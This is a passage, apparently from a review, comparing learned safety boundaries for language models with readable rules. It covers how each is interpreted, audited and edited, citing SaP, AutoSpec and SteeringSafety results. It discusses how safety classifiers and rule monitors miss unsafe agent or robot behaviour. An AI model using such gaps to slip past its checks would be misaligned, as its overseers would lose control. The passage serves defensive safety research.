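Anyone who knows the tool can understand the rule "this tool needs a supervisor's approval", but a boundary in SaP is a list of 16,384 weights and a threshold, and researchers have to work out its meaning afterwards. Chen and colleagues did this by hiding words in the text and measuring how much each boundary's response changed. One responded mainly to bullying, another to kidnapping, and a third to sexual content and, less strongly, abuse. This gives a researcher a rough idea of a boundary's subject, but a parent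 or a lawyer couldn't use it to find out what the model is allowed to write.

Training separate boundaries for each type of harm makes it clearer what each boundary covers. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14 categories and found that two boundaries per category were usually enough. On a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, the boundaries classified texts with roughly 95% to 99% accuracy in the 13 categories with results. The experiments tested only classification, so they don't show whether two boundaries are enough to correct a model's output. A label such as "privacy" also doesn't define what counts as a violation.

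An auditor can check a hard constraint by searching the agent's log for forbidden actions, provided the log records the relevant facts correctly. A boundary has no written definition to compare the output with, so the auditor has to test it on examples and judge the results. Those tests also need to cover other behaviours, because *SteeringSafety* (2025) describes interference between behaviours as a recurring obstacle to reliable steering.

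The difference is greatest for editing. A company can add or delete just the approval rule. To make SaP cover a new kind of harm, somebody has to collect labelled examples, and Tran and colleagues note that the existing boundaries may also need retraining. Their own method can combine separately trained constraints, which makes additions easier. With all 14 constraints, it reduced harmful answers on Qwen2 from 22.8% to 0.9%.

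Removing a constraint is less predictable. Each of those constraints came from a single category of harm, yet one alone reduced harmful answers across all categories to 4.7% on average. If the privacy constraint were deleted, the others might therefore still block much private material, and protection against violence could weaken slightly.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, asked ten practitioners to compare readable rules with the decisions of a language model that classified behaviour as safe or unsafe. On a five-point scale, the practitioners rated the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and the classifier 3.45. For ease of modification, the ratings were 4.83 and 2.73. This is limited evidence about SaP because the comparison was with a different kind of classifier, the group was small, and the ratings don't show whether people's edits would have worked.

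Readable rules can also be badly wrong. In the same paper, experts' rules for a household robot missed 35 of 52 unsafe recordings. AutoSpec proposes edits, such as adding an exception, based on recordings that people labeled safe or unsafe, and keeps the edits that improve the rules. The edited rules missed 3 unsafe recordings and raised 4 false alarms. The 52 are all the unsafe recordings in the dataset, so they probably include some that AutoSpec used for editing. On tasks not used for editing, the edited rules caught 89% of unsafe recordings, and 80% of their warnings were correct.

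Khandelwal and colleagues list working out an edit from feedback as one of the open problems, and AutoSpec partly solves it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* instead has a language model rewrite the specification after each round of warnings. AutoSpec's edits are easier to control because they can only combine conditions that a program already tests (16 to 24 in each domain), but they may not cover a new kind of hazard until a new test is added.
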